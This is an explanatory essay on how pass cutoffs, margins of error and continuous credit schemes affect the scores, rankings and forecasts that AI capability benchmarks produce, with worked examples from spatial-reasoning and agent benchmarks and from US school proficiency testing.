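An evaluator can publish the pass probability, q, next to the points without any extra testing. But q depends on the system's true accuracy, which nobody knows. If a system scores 81 out of 100, treating 81% as its true accuracy gives a q of 56%. Its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 74% to 87%, however, which would put q anywhere from 6% to 96%. Such a wide range at least shows readers that they shouldn't rely on the verdict.

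**A "too close to call" band.** The evaluator gives no verdict if the margin of error includes the cutoff. *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of logic puzzles for language models, calculates its margins with the Wilson interval, which works well for percentages:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√((p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the measured accuracy, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With 100 questions and a cutoff of 80%, any score from 74% to 86% is too close to the cutoff to tell whether the true accuracy is above or below it. With 1,000 questions, this range is 78% to 82%.

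The drawback is that many systems get no verdict. On the 100-question test, a system with a true accuracy of 84% falls in the band about three times out of four. The evaluator then has to ask more questions or look at other evidence, as US courts must do after *Hall*. The AGI scheme is well suited to gathering other evidence because its task descriptions already let graders try a system by hand. If the evaluator needs to publish a total before then, they can give a range, such as 55 to 57 points for a system with one 2-point ability in the band.

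Calculating a band like this takes only the score and the number of questions, but few evaluators used to publish any margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that most question-and-answer tests of language models still lacked one.

Factories apply a stricter rule by leaving a margin, called a guard band, between the specified limit and the limit for acceptance. If a shaft must be no thicker than 10 millimetres and the gauge can be off by 0.02, the manufacturer accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 or less, so a shaft that is too thick is unlikely to pass. For the 80% cutoff, a guard band of 1.645 standard errors raises the pass mark to 87 out of 100. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 80% then passes only 5% of the time.

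But with the guard band, a system with a true accuracy of 84%, which deserves to pass, fails three times out of four. The band also moves the unstable zone upwards rather than removing it, so systems with a true accuracy of about 87% now have an even chance of passing. A guard band makes sense when a false pass is much worse than a false fail, as it might be if a contract or a law depended on the verdict. In a general profile of abilities, it would make every system look weaker than it is, and the effect would be largest for shorter tests.

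Testing a system three times and taking the majority result makes a correct rating more likely on either side of the cutoff, but it costs three times as much. Pooling the 300 answers into a single score works better at the same cost, because the majority rule discards the difference between a narrow pass and a wide one. Neither method helps when a system's true accuracy equals the cutoff.

Retests do harm if a developer can keep the best result. With five attempts, a system with a true accuracy of 76% is more likely than not to pass at least once. The same problem arises when a developer tries five prompts and reports the most successful one. An evaluator therefore has to fix the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results before seeing any of them.

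An evaluator could make a rating switch back and forth less often by requiring a margin before changing it, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21. For example, a fail could become a pass only when the score is above 84%, and a pass could become a fail only when the score is below 76%. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, its rating would then change in about 13% of retests on 100 fresh questions. With a single cutoff at 80%, two successive results would differ half the time.

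The drawback is that the rating depends on history. Two systems that both score 80% can have different ratings because one used to be better and the other used to be worse. A new system has no earlier rating to keep. The margin also delays credit for real progress. If a new version raises a system's true accuracy from 79% to 83%, it has a 35% chance of earning the points at its first test, compared with 75% under the plain cutoff.

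## How cutoffs alter apparent progress and rankings

Even if an evaluator could measure accuracy without errors from bad luck, flawed questions or awkward prompts, a cutoff would still distort how fast a system seems to improve and how it compares with others.

Suppose a rating covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and an ability earns full credit at 80% accuracy or above and none below that. A system that starts at 78% on five abilities and 60% on the other five scores 0. The second version gains 3 percentage points on every ability and scores 50. The third gains another 15 percentage points on each and still scores 50. The fourth gains another 2 percentage points on each and scores 100.

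| Version | Accuracy on each half | Average accuracy | Total, cutoff 75% | Total, cutoff 80% | Total, cutoff 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78%, 60% | 69% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 81%, 63% | 72% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Third | 96%, 78% | 87% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Fourth | 98%, 80% | 89% | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Every improvement except the largest adds something when the cutoff is 80%, but only the largest does when the cutoff is 75% or 85%.

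The general rule is simple. With all-or-nothing credit, the total changes only when an accuracy crosses its cutoff:

change in total = points of abilities that rise past their cutoff − points of abilities that fall below it

If every accuracy rises by d, the total gains only the abilities that started between c − d and the cutoff c. Its growth therefore depends on how many abilities were just below the cutoff, as well as on how much the system improved. A developer who cared only about the total would work on abilities just below the cutoff, such as those at 78%, and ignore those at 60%.

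Cutoffs can also change rankings. If system A has 81% accuracy on five of the abilities and 20% on the other five, while system B has 79% on all ten, A wins by 50 points to 0, although its average accuracy is only 50.5%. If the cutoff were 75%, B would win by 100 to 50.

### Progress on SPACE

SPACE, one of the five tests for visual reasoning in the AGI scheme, provides a real case. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* They adapted its 15 tasks from research on how people and animals understand space. In five of them, the test-taker sees a tour of an environment and then has to, for example, pick the right map or find a shortcut. The other ten are smaller puzzles, such as rotating a shape in one's head or working out where the water will be in a tilted container. Most tasks are multiple-choice, with four options.

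As Khoja and Hiscott reported, scores on part of SPACE rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 70.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025), against 88.9% for people. People also average 88.9% on the eight small puzzles that use pictures and multiple-choice answers, so those puzzles are probably the part in question. (The GPT-4o figure is less certain. In the original results, 43.8% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over all ten puzzles and GPT-4o has 40.1%, so somebody may have mixed up the two models.)

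On these figures, GPT-5 closed 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people. But it received no credit for this gain of 27 percentage points under the 80% cutoff of Hendrycks and colleagues, while a further gain of just over 9 points would clear the cutoff.

The average hides large differences between the puzzles. People scored 100% on remembering the order in which blocks lit up, but only 78.5% on rotating shapes and exactly 80% on imagining a scene from another viewpoint. If the cutoff applied to each puzzle separately, the average person would fail the last two. The format also affects scores. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented the puzzles as grids of text characters instead of pictures, GPT-4o's average rose from 40.1% to 65.2%, partly because some of the text versions are easier. The AGI scheme doesn't specify a format, though pictures are presumably intended.

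Later models seem to have no published SPACE scores. For SpatialViz-Bench, another of the five tests, *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 50% on one task. The best model in the original study scored 36.25% on it, and people scored about 79%. If scores on the rest of the test were similar, the 80% cutoff would hide the improvement, and the average person would narrowly fail. Models have improved a lot since then, so some may have passed both tests by now.

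### "Percent proficient" in American schools

American schools had the same problem on a much larger scale. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, each state had to test its students and report the percentage who were "proficient", both overall and for groups such as low-income students. Each state chose its own cutoff. In *The problem with “proficiency”*, the education researcher Andrew Ho (2008) showed that trends, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps can all depend on where the cutoff lies.

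The same improvement can raise the percentage of proficient students by different amounts depending on the cutoff, because scores usually bunch together in the middle. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every student improves by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cutoff is at the old average, the percentage of proficient students rises from 50% to 58%. If the cutoff is two standard deviations higher, it rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. The students have made the same progress in both cases, but a newspaper would be more likely to report the first as a success.

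Gaps between groups are even more misleading. Suppose group A averages 550 on a test and group B averages 450, with a standard deviation of 100 in each group. If every student then gains 50 points, the real gap is still 100 points.

| Cutoff | Proficient before (A, B) | Gap before | Proficient after (A, B) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 98%, 84% | 14 percentage points | 99%, 93% | 6 |
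| 500 | 69%, 31% | 38 | 84%, 50% | 34 |
| 650 | 16%, 2% | 14 | 31%, 7% | 24 |

A state with a cutoff of 350 could report that it had more than halved the gap, while one with a cutoff of 650 would have to report that its gap had grown substantially.

If both groups really follow bell curves with the same spread, a statistician can undo the distortion. The inverse of the normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a distance from the cutoff in standard deviations, and the gap is:

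gap = Φ⁻¹(share of A above the cutoff) − Φ⁻¹(share of B above the cutoff)

In the table, this correction gives one standard deviation in every row, before and after. But real scores may not follow a bell curve, and Ho argued that such corrections are difficult without further data. He recommended looking at the whole distribution of scores. He also warned that the law rewarded schools only for raising scores near the cutoff. The developer in the ten-ability example faced the same incentive.

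The average score on New York's English test was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, but the percentage of proficient students rose from 68% to 71%, according to the education blog post *Why We Shouldn’t Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement* (Eduwonkette, 2008). More scores must have moved above the cutoff than below it, while losses elsewhere on the scale kept the average the same. The average rose by 2 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, in each of grades 3, 5 and 8, but the increases in the percentage of proficient students differed widely.

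Cutoffs apply to abilities in an AI profile as they do to students in a school, but a profile has far fewer abilities than a school has students. If a school has 500 students near the cutoff, its pass rate changes fairly smoothly as scores change, whereas the pass rate for a few dozen abilities changes in visible jumps.

### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers have also argued about whether such jumps are real. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small language models scored close to guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called abilities that appeared this way "emergent". If abilities can appear without warning, nobody can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do.

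Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. The score rises only from 0.1% to 11% as p rises from 50% to 80%, then climbs to 90% as p reaches 99%. This is the same multiplication as in the all-tests rule, applied within a single question.

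"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden improvements in ability come from the scoring method. The researchers took arithmetic results from models in the GPT-3 family and measured how far each answer was from the right one, instead of counting only exact matches, and the sudden improvement became smooth. A larger set of questions also showed that the small models got a few answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the apparent sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The researchers also trained simple networks to reproduce images and deliberately created a sharp jump by counting an image as a success only if its error was below a fixed limit.

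A cutoff on the final score makes the jump even sharper. If a model needed 80% accuracy on the ten-digit task to earn any points, it would get nothing until it had about 97.8% of the digits right, and full credit above that.

Wei answered that exact match is often what people care about. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use to them even if it earns partial credit. This is a fair defence of the scoring method, but a smoother measure might still have shown the improvement coming.

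Later work found jumps that don't depend on the scoring. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test results against a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, instead of its size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to a certain level, even when scored with continuous measures instead of accuracy. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already found in 2022 that small language models abruptly develop components that recognise a repeated sequence and continue it. The loss, which has no cutoff, fell visibly during the same short stretch of training.

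A new type of input can also cause a real jump. GPT-4 couldn't take in images, so no cutoff would have given it a point for visual processing. Scoring therefore explains many sudden abilities, but not all. An evaluator can often find the cause by plotting the same results on a continuous measure. If the jump disappears, the scoring rule probably caused it.

### EverydayBench at five cutoffs

Koyejo also helped develop *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test that shows how moving the cutoff affects current systems' results. It gives AI agents 77 everyday tasks to carry out on the live web, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day of backpacking. Because many different results can be acceptable, the test fixes the criteria for success in advance instead of the answer. A program checks things like arithmetic and file format, and another step compares the agent's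 claims with the web pages it cites. A language model then uses these findings to rate each part of the result from 1 to 5. A result in the wrong format gets 0 on every part.

The score for a task is the weighted average of these ratings, as a percentage of the maximum. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% and no part is rated below 3. Without the second condition, only 5 more of the 1,463 runs in the main comparison would pass.

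The share of all those runs that pass falls from 53.9% at a cutoff of 75% to 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. Someone could use the same results to report that AI agents complete more than half of everyday tasks or that they fail more than nine times out of ten.

Rankings changed much less. Huang and colleagues compared 19 configurations, each a particular model running in a particular agent program. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the ranking at the 85% cutoff was at least 0.94 for cutoffs from 75% to 90%, and 0.87 at 95%. With 19 places, a correlation of 0.94 means that a configuration typically moved about two places, and 0.87 means nearly three.

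That stability is partly due to how much the configurations differed. At a cutoff of 75%, the best one passed 86% of tasks and the worst 22%, and no reasonable cutoff would reverse that order. The choice of cutoff can more easily change the order of systems with closer scores. The table shows how many of 77 tasks each of six models passed, all at high reasoning effort, with the OpenAI models in order of version number.

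| Model | Cutoff 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 22 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 39 | 33 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 53 | 38 | 23 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 58 | 42 | 26 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63 | 57 | 42 | 26 | 12 |

GPT-6 Sol looks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at a cutoff of 80%, but worse at 85% and 90%. GPT-6.1 Sol passes 13 more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol at 75% and the same number at 90%. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from 18 tasks to none as the cutoff rises from 75% to 95%. Gaps between groups of students change with the cutoff in much the same way.

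The cutoff can also change whether more reasoning seems to help or hurt. With a cutoff of 75%, GPT-6 Sol passed 55 tasks at medium effort and 48 at high effort. With a cutoff of 85%, it passed 22 at medium effort and 30 at high effort. Each configuration did each task once, so random error could explain some of these differences. But the results for both cutoffs come from the same runs, so only the cutoff determines which effort level looks better.

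A ranking by average score, which needs no cutoff, has a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by pass rate at a cutoff of 85%. GPT-6 Sol, run in an agent program called Qwen Code, differs most between the two, ranking 17th of 19 by average score and eighth by pass rate. An agent that produces many excellent results and many complete failures would show this pattern. Which statistic a user prefers might depend on how serious a failure is.

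EverydayBench scores also depend on when the results are judged, because the web pages change. When Huang and colleagues judged the same set of results again 30 days later, the average score fell from 69% to 61%. Anyone who uses the test to measure progress has to judge the old and new systems at about the same time.

### Conclusions that survive a moved cutoff

If system A is at least as accurate as system B on every ability, A can't get fewer points than B, whatever the cutoffs and point allotments are. For the same reason, a system that gets worse at nothing can't lose points. But if B is more accurate on even one ability, an evaluator can put B ahead by setting the cutoff for that ability between the two accuracies and the other cutoffs too high for either system to reach.

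A weaker condition is enough when all abilities have the same cutoff and the same number of points. If each system's accuracies are sorted from best to worst and A's are at least as high as B's in every place, A gets at least as many points as B at any shared cutoff, even if the two systems are good at different things. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this condition at all five cutoffs, while those for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol don't. Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at the 75% and 80% cutoffs, level with it at 85% and 90%, and behind at 95%, so the results don't show which is better.

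The size of a gap, the speed of progress and the date of a jump can all change with the cutoff. An evaluator can check them by recalculating the total at several cutoffs, as Huang and colleagues did. Averaging the total over all cutoffs from 0% to 100% gives each ability points in proportion to its accuracy. In the ten-ability example, the first version would score 100 at cutoffs up to 60%, 50 at cutoffs between 60% and 78%, and 0 above that. Its average would be 0.60 × 100 + 0.18 × 50 = 69, the same as its average accuracy.

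### Forecasts from a stepped total

A trend in a stepped total is a poor guide to its future. Suppose the system in the ten-ability example improves by 3 percentage points a quarter. Its total jumps from 0 to 50 in the first quarter, stays there for the next five, and reaches 100 in the seventh. A forecaster who extended the line after the first quarter would expect 100 in the second, while one who looked at the total after six quarters would probably conclude that progress had stopped.

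The first mistake is easy to make with the AGI scheme's published totals. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 95 in about September 2028. That is close to Khoja's estimate of an even chance by the end of 2028, but Khoja and Hiscott used a better method, asking what kind of advance each missing ability would need. For visual reasoning, they relied on the accuracies on SPACE, which rose rapidly while the points stayed at zero.

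At least 12 of the 30 points depended on image and sound inputs, which a developer can add only once. The straight line also doesn't distinguish these one-time gains from other progress.

A forecaster can instead predict the accuracy on each test and apply the cutoffs afterwards. On SPACE, the reported scores rose by 27 percentage points in 15 months, or 1.8 a month. At that pace, a model would have reached 80% around January 2026. Raising the cutoff to 85% would have delayed the date by only about three months. On a test where models gain 2 percentage points a year, the same change would delay it by two and a half years. Predicted dates are therefore more reliable for abilities that improve quickly, if the pace holds, which becomes less likely as accuracy approaches 100%.

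A model earns the 2 points for visual reasoning only once it has reached the cutoff on all five tests. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster has to predict a date for each test and take the latest, so a good forecast for SPACE alone isn't enough.

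## Credit that rises continuously with performance

A forecaster who predicts accuracies and applies the cutoffs afterwards is already working on a continuous scale. An evaluator can use one for the rating itself. In the simplest version, credit rises in proportion to how far a system has come from guessing to human performance:

credit = (p − g) / (h − g)

Here p is the system's accuracy, g is the chance level and h is the human reference. A system that only guesses gets 0, and one that matches the human reference gets 1. A system that exceeds the reference gets more than 1, unless credit is capped at 1.

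### MindCube without the cutoff

MindCube tests whether an AI system can picture a place from a few photographs. In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected several views of each scene and generated questions about things outside the current view, such as what would be in front of you after a quarter turn. Hendrycks and colleagues give 1 point for this kind of spatial memory to a system that scores more than 90% on MindCube and more than 80% on VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms. Khoja and Hiscott report MindCube scores of 38.8% for GPT-4o and 59.7% for GPT-5, so neither earns the point.

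The number of answer options varies, and somebody who guessed would get 32.35% of the questions right on average. Yin and colleagues also had five people answer 1,050 of the questions. Their scores ranged only from 94.20% to 94.77%, with an average of 94.55%. On these figures, the two models earn:

- GPT-4o: (38.8 − 32.35) / (94.55 − 32.35) = 0.10
- GPT-5: (59.7 − 32.35) / (94.55 − 32.35) = 0.44

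A system exactly at the 90% cutoff would earn 0.93.

But the test has two versions. Hendrycks and colleagues specify MindCube Tiny, which has 1,050 questions, while the full test has 21,154. Questions about views from around a central object make up 86% of the full test and 57% of Tiny. GPT-4o's 38.8% matches its result on the full test, and it scored 36.5% on Tiny. Khoja and Hiscott don't specify the version for GPT-5. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first reported 47.6% for GPT-5 on Tiny, then 56.3% in revised results. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) adds newer scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for its own small model, which keeps training during the test.

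| System | Version of the test | Accuracy | Linear credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tiny | 36.5% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | Tiny, first result | 47.6% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | Tiny, revised result | 56.3% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | Not specified | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tiny | 63.9% | 0.51 |
| Spatial-TTT | Tiny | 76.2% | 0.70 |

Every row earns 0 under the cutoff. The three results for GPT-5 look consistent only because they all fall far below it. With linear credit they range from 0.25 to 0.44, so how the evaluators ran the test must have mattered a great deal.

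Linear credit also shows gains that the cutoff hides. Yin and colleagues raised a small model's score on Tiny from 37.8% to 70.7% by training it to map the scene and reason from the map. That gain earns (70.7 − 37.8) / 62.2 = 0.53 of the credit under the linear rule, but none under the cutoff.

Small errors in the human reference score change the credit only slightly. If people had scored 90% on MindCube instead of 94.55%, GPT-5's credit would have been 0.47 instead of 0.44. Errors matter more when people do only moderately better than chance. On LongBench v2, where experts got 53.7% and guessing gets 25%, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 3.5% of full credit, compared with 1.6% on MindCube.

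### Where the scale starts and stops

Cai and colleagues tested models on eight sets of spatial questions and applied the common correction for guessing, (p − g) / (1 − g), which uses a perfect score as the reference instead of the human score. Dividing a system's corrected score by the human corrected score gives the linear credit above, because the 1 − g cancels out.

| Test | GPT-5 (guessing = 0, perfect = 100) | People | GPT-5 relative to people |
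|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | 78.5 | 79.1 | 0.99 |
| SITE | 61.5 | 67.5 | 0.91 |
| SpatialViz-Bench | 34.8 | 76.6 | 0.45 |
| MindCube Tiny | 35.4 | 91.9 | 0.38 |
| MMSI | 20.1 | 96.3 | 0.21 |

GPT-5's score on SITE looks mediocre next to a perfect score but is close to the human score, because people find SITE hard too. Evaluators therefore need the human score to judge whether a system matches an educated adult.

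Subtracting the chance level assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A test by Cai and colleagues provides a check on this. They gave models each MMSI question several times with the answer options in a different order, and counted it as right only if the model was right every time. With four options, a blind guesser would get about one question in 256 right under this rule. GPT-5's score fell from 41.9% to 26.1%, and the score of its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, fell from 31.3% to 9.8%. The formula gives 22.5% and 8.4%, so it removes roughly the right amount.

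A system can also do worse than guessing. xAI's Grok 4 got −6.6 on SpatialViz-Bench on this scale, partly because the scoring program counts a question as wrong when it can't find an answer in the model's output. Most evaluators would stop the credit at 0, but then a guesser still gets credit for scoring above chance by luck, with nothing subtracted for scoring below it. On a test of 100 four-option questions with a human reference of 80%, a system that guessed every answer would earn about 3% of the credit on average. Starting the credit slightly above the chance level would lower that average.

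Four of the eight question types in VSI-Bench ask for a number, such as the floor area of a room. Each answer is checked against ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and its score is the share it meets, so credit rises in steps within a single question. If the room has 25 square metres and a model answers 22, the error is 12%, which meets eight of the ten tolerances and scores 0.8. Any error below 5% earns the maximum score of 1, so further accuracy adds no credit. In the table, the starting point is a score of 0.

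| Estimate | GPT-5 | People | Credit without a ceiling | Credit with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 53.6% | 94.3% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Distance | 33.6% | 47.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Size of an object | 73.7% | 60.4% | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Size of a room | 50.5% | 45.9% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Without the ceiling, GPT-5's skill at judging sizes partly makes up for its weakness at counting, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid. Their cutoff requires 80%, but people average 79.2% across all eight kinds of question, so the average person earns nothing for spatial memory, however well they do on MindCube.

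### Google's framework

Percentiles are another continuous scale, which Google DeepMind proposed using in March 2026. Its framework has ten abilities. Eight are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

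An evaluator who follows the framework first gives the AI system a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private so that developers cannot train systems on them, and an outside group should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues use a narrower group, "well-educated" adults, and Google cites their work among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. For each ability, the evaluator calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Google also wants every result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, which can come from poor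 tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability and random variation in a model's answers.

The framework is still a plan, and the profiles Google has published are for hypothetical systems. Google considers existing tests inadequate, and when it announced the framework, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where it saw the largest gaps.

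Google rates each ability by percentile and sets no pass mark, but its descriptions of some whole profiles bring back a cutoff at the median. A system below the human median on even one ability has "significant cognitive weaknesses", while one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example with five tests, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. The other 91% would have significant weaknesses by Google's description.

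Percentiles are also less precise when the sample of people is small. With 100 people, the percentile of a system at the median has a standard error of 5 percentile points. At the 99th percentile, which Google uses for its most demanding profile, the result would depend on one or two people.

### How steep percentiles can be

Suppose people average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and their scores follow a bell curve.

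| Accuracy | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.1 | 2 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 98 | 99.9 |

Raising accuracy from 75% to 85% moves a system from the 16th percentile to the 84th. The same gain from 85% to 95% adds only 16 percentile points. Near the average, one percentage point of accuracy adds about 8 percentile points.

If the standard deviation were 1 percentage point, systems at 79% and 81% would be at the 16th and 84th percentiles, and the scale would behave much like a cutoff at 80%. MindCube comes close to this. The five people who took it scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another, and a system at 90% would rank below all of them, as would every system in the MindCube table. A representative sample would probably vary more, but percentiles would still show little of the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

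The steepness also magnifies measurement error. On a 100-question test, a system with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score between the 21st and 79th percentiles. If an ability were worth up to 2 points, awarded in proportion to percentile, the system's credit would have a spread of about 0.5 points, compared with 1 point under a cutoff and 0.08 under linear credit. Hendrycks and colleagues add steps to the percentiles for Raven's matrices, which creates jumps on an already steep scale.

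### When the best systems tie

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, provide the best evidence of what continuous credit changes in practice. They scored the same published runs of AI agents under different rules. They looked mainly at tests where each task produces a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs, whereas each MindCube question is right or wrong and only the overall accuracy is continuous.

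They sorted the top ten models on each test into tiers. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier at each model that was significantly worse than the top model in the current tier, with a 5% chance of any false split. A test with more tiers can distinguish more of the models.

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests that usually have no perfect solution, only better and worse ones. Dong and colleagues compared 145 models. The official score, average contest performance, divides the top ten into three tiers. If each contest is instead scored pass or fail, with a pass for matching the median human contestant, the top ten form a single tier, because five models pass 39 of the 40 contests.

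Adding partial credit below the median human still leaves only one tier if credit stops at that level. Keeping the pass-or-fail rule up to the median human and adding credit only for the margin above it restored all three tiers. The lost information was about performance above the median human, where 48% of the runs were.

| Test | Models | Runs above the reference | Official score | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above it too |
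|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 145 | 48% | 3 tiers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 18 | 71% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 7 | 36% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | 27 | 11% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks (mostly software) | 20 | 4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not available |

The case for continuous credit is less clear in the lower rows. MLE-bench officially scores whether a model wins a medal, and this pass-or-fail rule separated the leading models better than either graded score. Dong and colleagues calculated an index that is near 0 when the top five models are clearly apart and near 1 when their differences are within the noise. It was 0.10 for the pass-or-fail rule and 0.73 for the score with credit above the reference. Few runs reached the gold-medal level, so giving credit above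 it could add little, and a few extreme results on individual contests made the graded score noisy.

On SWE-fficiency, the official score is continuous but did worst of all, putting all seven models in a single tier. Scoring each task continuously achieves little if the evaluator then combines the scores badly. The official score combines them with a harmonic mean, which Fourati's coherence measure also uses in part. A system that scores 1 on nine tasks and 0.05 on a tenth has a harmonic mean of only 0.34.

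Ties above the human level matter only to somebody who wants to compare systems there, which the AGI definition doesn't require.

### A higher cutoff or several

When the best models all pass a test, the usual response is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench by raising the cutoff while keeping the tasks the same. They split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

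| Rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Cutoff that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six cutoffs per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Linear credit, no ceiling | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Percentile among the earlier models | 2 | 2 | 0% |
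| Log-ratio, no upper limit | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Log-ratio, upper limit of 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring a model to match the contest winner separated the later models somewhat, but it gave zero on every task to 89% of the earlier models and even to 73% of the later ones. A cutoff that suited the earlier models put the top ten later models back into one tier. A single cutoff can separate only systems of roughly one level of ability, and raising the cutoff raises that level.

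Six cutoffs per task worked much better and separated the later models into three tiers again. An evaluator who prefers stepped credit can therefore get most of the benefit of continuous credit, as long as some steps are above the human level.

The evidence has limits. With only 40 tasks, counts above two tiers are not very reliable. Dong and colleagues had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models, although the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same result. AlgoTune supports the finding only weakly. Dong and colleagues also didn't simulate the new tasks that a real new version of a test would have.

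### The clipped log-ratio score

The score in the last row of that table starts from a measured quantity, J, such as a program's runtime. It compares J with a baseline and with a reference, usually a human or expert result:

credit = log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The credit can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, and a solution that fails the test's basic checks gets 0. The evaluator averages the credit over all tasks.

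Suppose a program initially takes 80 seconds and an expert cuts that to 20. A system that cuts it to 40 gets a credit of log(40 / 80) / log(20 / 80) = 0.5, because it halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. The table compares this with two forms of linear credit without a ceiling, one based on the seconds saved and the other on the increase in speed.

| Runtime | Linear in seconds | Linear in speed | Clipped log-ratio |
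|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 second | 1.32 | 26.3 | 3 |

Linear credit gives very different results depending on whether the same performance is measured in seconds or as speed. On ALE-Bench, where scores in one contest span four orders of magnitude, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the score with linear credit and 11% with the log-ratio.

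Dong and colleagues derived the logarithm from two requirements. The credit shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it has to be a function of the ratio x = J / baseline. Successive improvements should also earn the sum of their separate credits, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that meet both requirements are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by log(reference / baseline) gives the reference a credit of 1.

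The upper limit of 3 is a convention that prevents a single task from dominating when the reference barely beats the baseline. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast, so without a limit a system that doubled the speed would earn almost 700 times the expert's credit. On ALE-Bench, the limit affected only 4% of runs, but removing it merged the earlier top ten into one tier.

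The formula suits quantities with a natural zero, such as runtime. Dong and colleagues recommend linear credit with the same limits for other quantities, including many measures used in data-science contests.

### Small differences and faulty checks

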